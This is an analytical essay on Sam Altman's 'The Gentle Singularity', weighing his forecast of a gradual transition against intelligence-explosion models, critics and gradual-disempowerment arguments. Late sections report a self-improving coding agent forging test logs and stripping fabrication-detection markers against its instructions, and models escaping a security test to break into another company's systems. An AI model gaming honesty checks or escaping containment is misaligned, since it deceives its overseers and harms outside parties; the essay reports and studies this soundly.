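# Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and the claim that people will still swim in lakes in the 2030s

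## What the sentence says and where it stands in the essay

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published the short essay *The Gentle Singularity* on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. He argues that AI far more capable than people is close, that the process leading to it has already begun, and that people will find the change easier to live through than it sounds. By April 2026 nearly 600,000 people had read the essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Several readers picked out the sentence in which he predicts that people will still do ordinary things in the 2030s, such as swim in lakes.

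Altman expects an extraordinary decade, so the forecast is not trivial. He opens the essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and says in the next sentence that superintelligence is near. Most of these terms are older than OpenAI, and Altman alters the meaning of some of them.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.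 This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the term "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge argued that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Machines that did this faster still would, he argued, begin a period as different from human history as people are from other animals. He called the start of that period the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005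 or after 2030. Vinge credited an earlier use of the word to John von Neumann, who, according to a colleague, spoke of a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

If Vinge was right, nobody can say what people will be doing in the decade after the singularity, yet Altman predicts that they will still swim in lakes. His sentence is nearly the opposite of von Neumann's phrase. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's argument into three steps: computers reach human-level intelligence (A), they then raise their own intelligence rapidly and repeatedly (B), and this makes the world utterly unrecognisable (C). Since each step needs the one before, the probability of all three is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B). Nielsen thought that a reasonable person could put the last factor anywhere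 from 0.2 to 0.9, so even someone sure of A and B could doubt C. Altman is roughly in that position, since he accepts machines far beyond human ability and some form of self-improvement but doubts that the result will be unrecognisable in the ways that matter most.

"Event horizon" is a metaphor from physics, where it means the boundary around a black hole that nothing inside, not even light, can escape. According to ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, Vinge had also compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the edge of a black hole, past which the old rules no longer apply. Altman seems to mean mainly that there is no way back.

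Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about whether it would be fast or slow. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, judged from the essay's title that Altman expects a slow takeoff, or at least a "slowish" one. Altman described researchers using AI to speed up their work on AI, and he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He did not claim that machines in 2025 were already improving themselves unaided.

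Altman stretches the meaning of "singularity" more than that of any other word. In *The Merge* (2017), he complained that it implies a single moment, whereas he expected people and machines to merge gradually, which would make the change hard to notice. By 2025 he was using the word again, with "gentle" in front of it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of the word to mean an unmistakable break. For Altman, the singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal.

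A singularity of that kind is hard to date. In July 2026 Altman told an interviewer that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Anyone checking his forecasts has to look at the specific things he said would happen, because the word "singularity" alone is too vague to test.

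### The sentence and its neighbours

The lakes sentence is the second of two in the essay's eighth paragraph. The first is "In the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different." Altman then writes that people "will still love their families, express their creativity, play games ..." In the next paragraph, which opens with "But", he writes that the decade will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in other ways that are still very important. He adds that nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go, and that people are about to find out.

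Altman says that the 2030s *may* not be wildly different in the most important ways and that they are *likely* to be wildly different in others. Taken literally, his wording expresses more confidence in the difference than in the sameness. A reader who sees only the sentence about lakes gets the opposite impression, because that sentence uses "will" and the "may" is in the one before it.

Altman's list of love, creativity, games and swimming covers family life and leisure but leaves out work, money and politics. Later in the essay he expects "whole classes of jobs" to go away, and he speculates that by 2035 people might be starting to colonise space or connecting their brains directly to computers. In the same passage he writes that many people will choose to live much as they do now, while some will probably decide to "plug in". So part of the sameness he forecasts depends on people choosing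 it.

Readers have shortened the passage in two ways. In *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one reader reduced it to "People still swim in lakes" and took it as an assurance that nothing truly meaningful was changing. That drops the "may" and the next paragraph, in which Altman says nearly the opposite. *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?*, from the newsletter Absolutely Agentic, quotes both sentences, including the "may", but stops before the next paragraph's "But" and mocks what is left. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more careful in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, telling his readers to notice both the "may" and how low a bar the list sets.

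The full passage is easier to defend than the sentence on its own, but it is much less comforting and harder to test. A claim that "may" hold "in the most important ways" is compatible with almost any outcome if its defender gets to decide which ways are important.

### Earlier and later versions of the thought

Altman had made a similar point four months earlier in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle complex problems at human level in many fields). He wrote that life would go on mostly the same "in the short run", and that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. They would still fall in love, start families, fight online and hike in nature. As in "The Gentle Singularity", he begins the next paragraph with "But" and predicts enormous change, here to society and the economy over the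 long term.

The two passages have the same structure but cover different periods. In February, Altman predicted that 2025 would be much like the year before and that later years would not. That was a safe forecast, since most years resemble the one before. In June he extended the prediction of sameness to a decade in which he also expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant". Because he now expected sameness and upheaval in the same years, he separated them by importance instead of by time. The June claim is far bolder than the one about hiking in 2025, though it sounds almost identical, and it relies on his wider argument that the change will arrive gradually.

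Later texts give reasons for the claim, though not always the same one. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI forecast rapid progress over the next few years but expected day-to-day life to feel "surprisingly constant", because "the way we live has a lot of inertia". It cited as precedent the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. People had talked about that milestone for decades, but not much about the world changed when AI passed it. This prediction is about how life will *feel*, which is narrower than how life will be. In the same text, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and allowed that the basic social and economic contract might have to change.

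A month later, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman came closest to repeating the lakes sentence. He called it almost certain that OpenAI would build superintelligence within ten years and expected the future to "feel weird". Yet he wrote that, in some sense, daily life and the things people care about most "will change very little". His reason this time was that people will remain much more interested in what other people do than in what machines do. A writer at The Decoder, a news site about AI, found this picture of superintelligence alongside a little-changed daily life "somewhat paradoxical".

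Inertia can explain why people keep their habits for a while after better tools arrive, but not why they would keep them permanently. A lasting interest in other people, if it is as deep as Altman thinks, would explain why some things never change. Of the two reasons, only this one could support a forecast about a decade of superintelligence.

Altman cited inertia again in an August 2026 interview, this time to explain a forecast that had gone wrong. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly. In the interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he conceded that he had underestimated the inertia of people and of the economy. As an example, he said that he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still clicked through his email and copied and pasted as he had for twenty years.

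Altman's other remarks from that year suggest that he expects daily life to change considerably. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. Before it came, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and ended much of their day at sunset. The change was gradual and uneven, but as access spread, "ordinary life changed". In the December interview that Sanders reports, Altman predicted that people looking back in 20 or 30 years "will not believe how bad we have it". Neither remark directly contradicts the lakes sentence, since a family that got electric light could still go swimming, even as much of its working day became unrecognisable. But the remarks do rule out reading the sentence to mean that Altman expects people's days to look much as they do now.

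### Three claims in one sentence

What, then, does the sentence commit him to? Readers can take at least three different claims from it, and different evidence would refute each.

The plainest claim is that people in the 2030s will be alive and free to enjoy simple things. For that to be true, there must be no catastrophe that kills most people, and no human or machine may take away the freedom to spend an afternoon at a lake. Good made his forecast conditional on the machine being docile. Altman has a condition too, though he states it much later in the essay, where the first step in his proposed path is to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. In the sentence about lakes, he assumes that this work, or something else, will have succeeded.

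Altman also makes a values claim, that what matters most in life will not change. It rests on the words "in the most important ways", and measurement alone cannot settle it, because it depends on how one ranks the parts of life. Altman puts family, creativity and play at the top. Someone who ranks useful work or a say in how society runs just as high could agree that everything on his list will continue and still reject the claim.

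The transition claim is that living through the change will feel manageable. Altman implies this in his title and writes later in the essay that the experience will probably feel "impressive but manageable", though he does not state it in the lakes sentence. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, treats the title as the start of an effort to persuade, a suggestion that the impact will be big but manageable and even mundane. The relevant evidence is about pace, such as how quickly jobs disappear and whether governments and families can keep up.

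Survival does not guarantee an easy transition. People swam in lakes all through the 1930s, though few of them would have called the decade gentle. A calm period does not guarantee survival either. If people were to lose control of AI suddenly, the years before might feel manageable, and a calm 2025 or 2026 would then have been poor evidence about survival.

Altman hedges two of the three claims. He uses "may" for the values claim and "probably" for the transition claim, but a plain "will" for the survival claim, which has by far the most at stake. This is presumably because the survival claim can seem commonplace in a list of families, games and lakes.

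## Altman's case that the change will feel gradual

Of these three claims, Altman argues mainly for the one about the transition, which he expects to be manageable. His reasons are scattered through the essay. He says that people get used to each advance in AI, and that progress follows a smooth curve without a sudden break. He expects many jobs to vanish, but says a much richer society can afford new policies and people will find new things to do. Much of what they do will be for each other, he argues, because people care about other people more than about machines. All of this depends on a plan in which developers solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

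### Wonders become routine

Altman writes that after "some initial shock", most people have got used to living with remarkable digital intelligence. He says people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. When it made life-saving diagnoses, they began to ask when it would develop cures, and when it wrote a small computer program, they wondered when it would create an entire company. He writes that "this is how the singularity goes", with wonders becoming routine and then "table stakes", the minimum people expect.

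How startling an advance feels depends on how far it exceeds what people expected. Altman predicts that expectations will rise as quickly as capabilities, so a year of enormous progress would feel much like the year before. This plausibly explains how astonishment wears off, but change is also hard for other reasons, such as when a clerk loses the job of drafting contracts to software that no longer surprises them.

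### One smooth curve

Altman's next reason is that technological progress is exponential. He writes that an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He asks readers to compare how a forecast of near-human AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

The numbers bear him out as far as they go. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every year, and that observers in 2025 and 2030 each call the level of their own day 1:

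| Year | Level as seen from 2025 | Level as seen from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1/32 |
| 2030 | 32 | 1 |
| 2035 | 1,024 | 32 |

Both observers see a 32-fold rise in the next five years and almost no growth behind them, as would an observer at any other date. A steep rise ahead is therefore not evidence of a coming rupture, since people in 2020 faced an equally steep one and got through it. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a rupture only because the graph rises steeply.

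Altman does not say what the curve measures, though, and its shape depends on the measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. General measures of AI have the same problem.

Steady doubling can also become harder to live with, because each year adds about as much as all the earlier years combined. People who notice only proportional change may not mind, but a regulator that can examine only a fixed number of new products a year would fall further and further behind.

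### When the doublings get shorter

The comparison with 2020 works only if the doubling time stays roughly constant, and Altman describes several feedback loops that could shorten it. AI helps researchers build better AI, and he writes that "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different" if they can do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". The money AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Robots might one day run the whole supply chain for making robots, from digging up minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, and also build chip plants and data centres. Altman writes that this would also make the rate of progress "quite different".

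Kahn, writing in Fortune nine days after the essay appeared, found some support for the research loop in the "Darwin Goedel Machine", a coding agent from the AI researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. The agent took a programming test, reviewed its performance logs, then proposed and made one change to its own code. The researchers tested the new version and repeated the process. They archived every working version, including those that scored worse than the versions they came from, so that the agent could return to an older one instead of following a dead end. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding benchmark, had risen from 20% to 50%. On another test, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, compared with 16% for the best hand-coded agent. Kahn concluded that Altman might well be right about the takeoff.

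Suppose, then, that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. The total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months.

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The first five take 23 and a quarter months and bring a 32-fold rise, and the next five bring another 32-fold rise in about three weeks. All these points lie on the curve 24 / (24 − *t*), where *t* is the time in months. The curve has no kinks or jumps before month 24, and it looks flat behind and vertical ahead, as Altman describes. But smooth growth can still become too fast for people to live with. On this curve, the level rises by about 4 percent in the first month and without limit in the last.

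Ord finds this series in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and so on, until speed became infinite after four years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and in this sense the word does mean a definite moment.

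A much milder assumption than halving gives the same kind of result. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time the previous one took, with *q* below 1, the whole series lasts the length of the first doubling divided by (1 − *q*). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate *q* at about 0.76 for a world in which AI does all AI research, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. After about 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. The full series would end before month 19, though Chan, Winter and colleagues stress that real constraints make infinite progress impossible.

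Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI is one of the paper's authors, so the worry is not confined to Altman's critics. Pachocki and his co-authors agree with Altman about the past, describing the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that, if AI research were fully automated, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress fitting into less than one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years doing so.

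### What could stop the series

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite period only if each trip round the feedback loop keeps getting shorter without limit. Ord shows that if each trip takes some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a given period, and the level stays finite however much each trip adds. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, take only seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. The Darwin Goedel Machine was roughly this kind of loop, since it rewrote its own code but not the underlying language model. Loops that improve the model's training take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

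Ideas may also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a number *r*, the returns to research effort, to express whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to overcome this difficulty. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the plausible range for two of them extends below 1, so the estimates are weak grounds for predicting either outcome.

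*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats AI research as a combination of thinking and the computing power needed to run experiments. A runaway process is possible only if extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Otherwise, a million automated researchers would mostly be waiting for the same machines. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this kind of substitution mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this method can be extended. A training run can also last three months or more, and some research tasks may take longer to automate than others.

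Altman's loop of robots building more robots would move even more slowly, because mines, factories and power stations take years to build. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres, but the supply of power would still limit how much AI anyone could run.

These limits make an infinite series very unlikely, but they do not guarantee a comfortable pace. If the doubling time shrank from 12 months to 6 to 3 and then stayed at 3, growth would again be a smooth exponential, but sixteenfold a year instead of twofold. Ord makes a similar point about a plain tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the curve's basic shape. He thinks that alone could be dangerously fast, and it is the same rate that Altman raises in his essay. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that the change will feel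 gradual, which depends almost entirely on how short the doubling time gets. Sanders reports that in December 2026 Altman said full recursive self-improvement would need limits on how fast and how far it goes.

### New work and old habits

Altman's answer to job losses is that the world will be getting richer so quickly that "we'll be able to seriously entertain new policy ideas we ...". He doubts that society will adopt a new social contract all at once and expects gradual changes to add up over a few decades. He names no policy, and being able to afford one doesn't mean that society will adopt it.

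Altman said in an August 2026 conversation with the podcaster David Senra that promises of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, leave out what many people value most. He listed autonomy, personal freedom and a say in their own future (TechSpot, *We've all been too ambitious*, 2026).

His argument therefore depends more on his other kind of relief, new work. "If history is any guide", he writes, people will find new things to do and want, and he cites the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. An obvious objection is that machines then replaced muscle and some routine skills, whereas superintelligence could do the new jobs too. Altman answers that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care very much about machines. That would protect jobs that customers want a person to do, even if a machine could do them better.

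Altman gives the example of a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would say that many people today have fake jobs and are just playing games because they have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that they will feel important and satisfying to the people doing them.

Altman's comparison with the farmer is a good answer to anyone who thinks work loses its meaning once survival no longer depends on it, but it is less helpful on wages. Today's "fake" jobs pay because someone needs the result and, until recently, only a person could supply it. A preference for human company might keep many people employed as teachers, nurses or performers, but Altman does not estimate how many, or what they would earn. The comparison also skips the thousand years in between, including what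 happened to the farmers who had to leave the land.

James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, gives a different reason to expect gradual change. He is "baseline sympathetic" to the thesis because important technologies have historically taken a while to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. He considers the essay a serious piece but calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and he reads it as a well-timed answer to public anxiety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis also saw no sign of a short timeline in mid-2025 in broad economic data, business adoption, or the financial and prediction markets. The only evidence he saw for one was heavy investment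 in the industry and the statements of its chief executives.

Altman has since moved towards this view. He told Senra that the economy's inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower", and that he was grateful for it. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect gentle change than a smooth curve, because AI can double in capability within months while a hospital takes years to change how it works. But the same inertia would delay the wealth that is supposed to pay for new policies. It also protects people only where adoption depends on their habits, and few human habits would slow a robot factory that builds more robots.

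### Alignment first, then distribution

Near the end of the essay, Altman proposes that developers first solve alignment well enough to "robustly guarantee" that AI serves what people collectively want over the long term. They would then lower the price of superintelligence and spread access to it, so that no single person, company or country holds too much of it. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on. He expects plenty of mistakes and writes that "some things will go really wrong", but he trusts society to learn and adapt.

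His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed. He writes that the algorithms are incredibly good at keeping people scrolling and clearly understand their short-term preferences, but that they do it by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what people want in the long run. The systems are misaligned because they are so good at the wrong task, and greater capability would make them worse. Alignment comes before wide distribution in his plan because, as he warns earlier in the essay, a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm.

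The example fits poorly with the rest of his case. Social media feeds arrived gradually and people got used to them, so the change was gentle by his first test. It was also harmful, partly because the habit formed so easily. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, welcomes most of the essay but suspects that the gentleness of the change may be the most dangerous part. He argues that sudden shocks can force people to adapt, while a change that is gradual and then sudden can catch whole societies unprepared.

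Kahn had a related reservation, which came from the same experiment that had persuaded him about the takeoff. The Darwin Goedel Machine sometimes reported software tests it had never run and forged logs of successful results. The researchers then rewarded it for reducing such fabrications. It often did, but in other cases it removed the markers they used to detect fabrications, although its instructions explicitly forbade this. They caught the cheating easily because they could see every code change and the agent could not alter the record. Kahn left open whether the singularity would be gentle.

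A self-improving system that games the test of its own honesty is a small example of what the alignment stage has to prevent, and faster feedback loops would leave less time to do so. By November 2026, Altman was calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in addition to alignment and wide access. He and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed these limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

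## The critics who say it will not be gentle, and those who say it is not happening

Altman's critics disagree with each other at least as sharply as they disagree with him. Some accept that superintelligence may be close and think he is far too calm about it. Others doubt that anything like a singularity is under way. If those sceptics are right, people will still swim in lakes in the 2030s because AI will have changed little in the world.

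### A very low bar

In his June 2025 reply, Mowshowitz observed that people in 1000 BCE did everything on Altman's list, and that people in 100,000 BCE plausibly did too. He asked whether that would count as "not wildly different". He takes Altman to be saying essentially that people will be alive in the 2030s, and answers, "Well, I hope so!"

Love, play and swimming have also survived the arrival of farming, cities and industry, so they may well survive another upheaval, as Altman predicts. But people remained the most capable beings on the planet through all of those changes, and Altman expects that to end.

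Altman writes that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything". Mowshowitz replies that nobody adapts to being dead or to losing the resources they need to live, and that adapting won't let people compete with something far more capable. He also expects superintelligent AI to do any new jobs, except those that only count if a human does them.

Mowshowitz's example is chess, where a person and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone for a while after computers began to beat the best players. Then the person stopped adding anything. He thinks medical diagnosis is going the same way, and that a doctor who rejects the AI's opinion is arguably already making the results worse. He therefore sees little future in the slow merge of people and machines that Altman predicts.

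Yet people still play chess against each other, and as Mowshowitz notes, they want the players to do it without machines. That fits Altman's forecast that people will keep playing games and stay interested in each other. Chess is less encouraging about employment, because spectators watch it for the contest, while patients mostly want the right diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine.

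Ars Technica went further than Mowshowitz and read the essay's central thesis as AI being "all upside". That is unfair, since Altman puts alignment first in his plan and expects some things to go badly wrong. Mowshowitz quotes both passages and is still dissatisfied. He objects that "Solve the alignment problem" states a goal without a method and is hard to reconcile with the promise of wide access. If every AI acts on what people collectively want, it is unclear how much freedom individual users would have, or who would decide what the collective wants. Altman says society should start discussing such questions soon, but Mowshowitz complains that Altman is himself avoiding the discussion.

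Two people quoted in the same post disagree about Altman's definition of alignment. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland worries that developers may be unable to give a superintelligence any chosen goal at all, and thinks Altman's example of social media feeds makes the problem look like a choice between short-term and long-term goals. Jeffrey Ladish thinks the target is about right but calls Altman "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

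Mowshowitz defends Altman on one point, his failure to name the new policies that a richer society could afford. The wealth doesn't exist yet, and anyone who proposes a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable invites attack. That is a reasonable excuse for being vague about welfare policy, but not about alignment, which has to come before the wealth in Altman's own plan.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

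In January 2025, five months before Altman's essay, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, even if developers solved alignment, at least in the sense that each AI did what its owner asked. They called this gradual disempowerment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how they expect it to happen. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material comes to shape what people see and believe, perhaps by exploiting their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs a state that is effective but no longer gives citizens a real part in governing. These changes reinforce one another until institutions stop serving human interests and people can no longer reverse the process.

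The argument rests on the idea that institutions look after people partly because they need them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, restates the claim that as people become less central to running a system, they become less able to keep it in line with human values. For example, a government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to care whether its citizens can work. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, it would have less reason to care. Nobody has to intend this outcome. Each company that replaces its managers with AI may just be keeping up with a competitor that has already done so.

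*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes. It calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. They might still hold formal authority, much as the British king does while the government acts in his name.

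People in such a world could love their families, play games and swim in lakes, so Altman's sentence about lakes would be true. The change might even have felt gentle, and only his claim about "the most important ways" would still be in dispute.

Altman's plan to spread access widely would help stop one company or country from taking control. It would do less to counter competition that pushes everyone to hand decisions to AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats this as a second phase that begins once alignment has worked. People would then have to keep effective control over the future while AI outperformed them at essentially everything, by a growing margin. The alternative is to plan for a future that people don't control and try to make it a good one, which he thinks is possible but very hard.

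*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about handing control to AI. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. The post guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and suggests that society could deal with the problems as they emerge. Altman takes the same approach, which works only if people notice they are losing influence while they still have enough of it to act.

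The available evidence concerns individuals. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents the effects in its title as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, because sustained use may erode the abilities people need to take part. These effects fall far short of a society losing control, since someone who gives up sooner on a hard problem can still vote or go on strike. *Who's in Charge?* suggests how the individual effects could lead to a wider loss of control. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If the people in those teams let the AI's values displace their own, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while people were nominally doing it. This would be the middle stage of Mowshowitz's chess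 story, in which people are still on the team but contribute less and less.

### Why people might fight back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. Some will become attached to AI, while others will react against pressure to use it. Countries will also adopt it at different speeds, so society's path could branch or even reverse.

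He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs might change how they vote or refuse to retrain, long before any machine could replace them. Forecasts such as Altman's help create these expectations, and readers may notice his claim that the takeoff has started more than his assurance that it will be gentle.

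The election forecaster Nate Silver reached a similar conclusion in early 2026, arguing that the singularity would not be gentle because AI would have large political effects that nobody could foresee in detail. Later that year, in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, he discussed how a backlash against data centers had surprised Silicon Valley and how it might affect the midterm elections. The backlash modestly supports his forecast. Opposition to local construction is ordinary politics, but this opposition arose before most people had felt much effect from AI in their own lives. The industrial revolution, which Altman cites for its new jobs, also brought riots and revolutions.

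Resistance to AI makes both gradual disempowerment and a gentle transition less likely. Altman's scenario depends on people pushing back hard enough to keep their influence, but through elections and regulation instead of open conflict. He wants society to set broad bounds on AI, which suggests he has something like this in mind, though he does not discuss what would happen if many people rejected the technology itself.

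### The charge of hype

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead attacked the essay's promises, within hours of its publication. Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Marcus wrote that Altman "keeps doubling down on bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep". He added a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about the technology. Marcus had long criticised Altman's main strategy of scaling, or building ever larger models with more data and computing power.

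Altman answered that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was a troll or "just extremely intellectually dishonest". He pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and to people who called AI the biggest change ever to their productivity. Marcus replied that he would praise OpenAI if it weren't for the hype, which had "massively overstated" what the technology could do then and in the near future.

Altman answered the comparison with Theranos well, since OpenAI's product plainly worked for a great many people. But he did not address the complaint about superintelligence, because a popular website can be a sound business without being an early stage of the singularity.

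The economist Robin Hanson questioned a smaller claim in the essay, that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. He asked why, if so, their wages weren't two or three times higher. Mowshowitz asked an OpenAI model, o3-pro, and relayed its answer that wages follow bargained revenue more than raw output and that both lag new technology by years. The delay is plausible, but it also means that wages can't confirm Altman's claim, which rests on scientists' own reports.

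*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the sceptical case more formally. It finds no sign of recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment in the record through 2025, and argues that sixty years without either should lower people's estimates of the probability of near-term catastrophe. It urges governments to focus on already visible harms, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

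Sixty years without self-improvement counts heavily only against people who expected an early takeoff. Suppose a believer in a late takeoff had put the chance of seeing no self-improvement by 2025 at 95%, and a sceptic had put it at 100%. By Bayes' rule, its absence multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 100/95, or only about 1.05. The paper also acknowledges that its data cannot rule out later acceleration.

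### Is this the singularity?

In an episode of the Relentless podcast released in late July 2026, Altman said that humanity was now in the singularity. "This is the moment," he added, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk also said that the singularity had arrived.

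Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, disagree with Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They use Vinge's definition of the singularity, which they take to require that machines improve themselves repeatedly and exceed human intelligence, and argue that current systems do neither.

On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter point out that a language model stops learning before anyone uses it. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data selected by people, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. They accept that models help with parts of this work, such as generating training data or writing code, but only within a process that people start.

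This is accurate about the models, but it doesn't refute Good's argument, which only needs machines that can design better machines. If one model does most of the work of building its successor, and the successor does the same, the process is recursive even though no model edits its own weights. Training runs would make each round slow, which would limit the speed of a takeoff. The people who start each round could in principle stop it, so it also matters how much of the work they still understand and direct.

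Riemer and Peter also object that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. AI has no body or needs, yet it drafts contracts better than almost anyone and fails at some things any child can do. They write that asking which is more intelligent "does not compute".

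They may be right that no overall ranking exists, but little in the dispute depends on one. A clerk can lose a job to software that is better only at the clerk's work, and an intelligence explosion would require machines to be better mainly at AI research. The objection does count against anyone, including Altman, who talks as though progress in mathematics or programming must carry over to everything else.

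Riemer and Peter blame the July incident on poor security at OpenAI. They argue that the models had no goals of their own and were simply trying to pass the test they had been given. The analyst Brian Jackson told Fortune much the same, adding that OpenAI had been able to shut the models down. Both accounts weigh against the idea of a machine waking up, but they don't ease concerns about alignment, because a system that pursues an assigned task in ways its makers never wanted is a standard example of the alignment problem. Riemer and Peter also think this is worth worrying about and call for guardrails.

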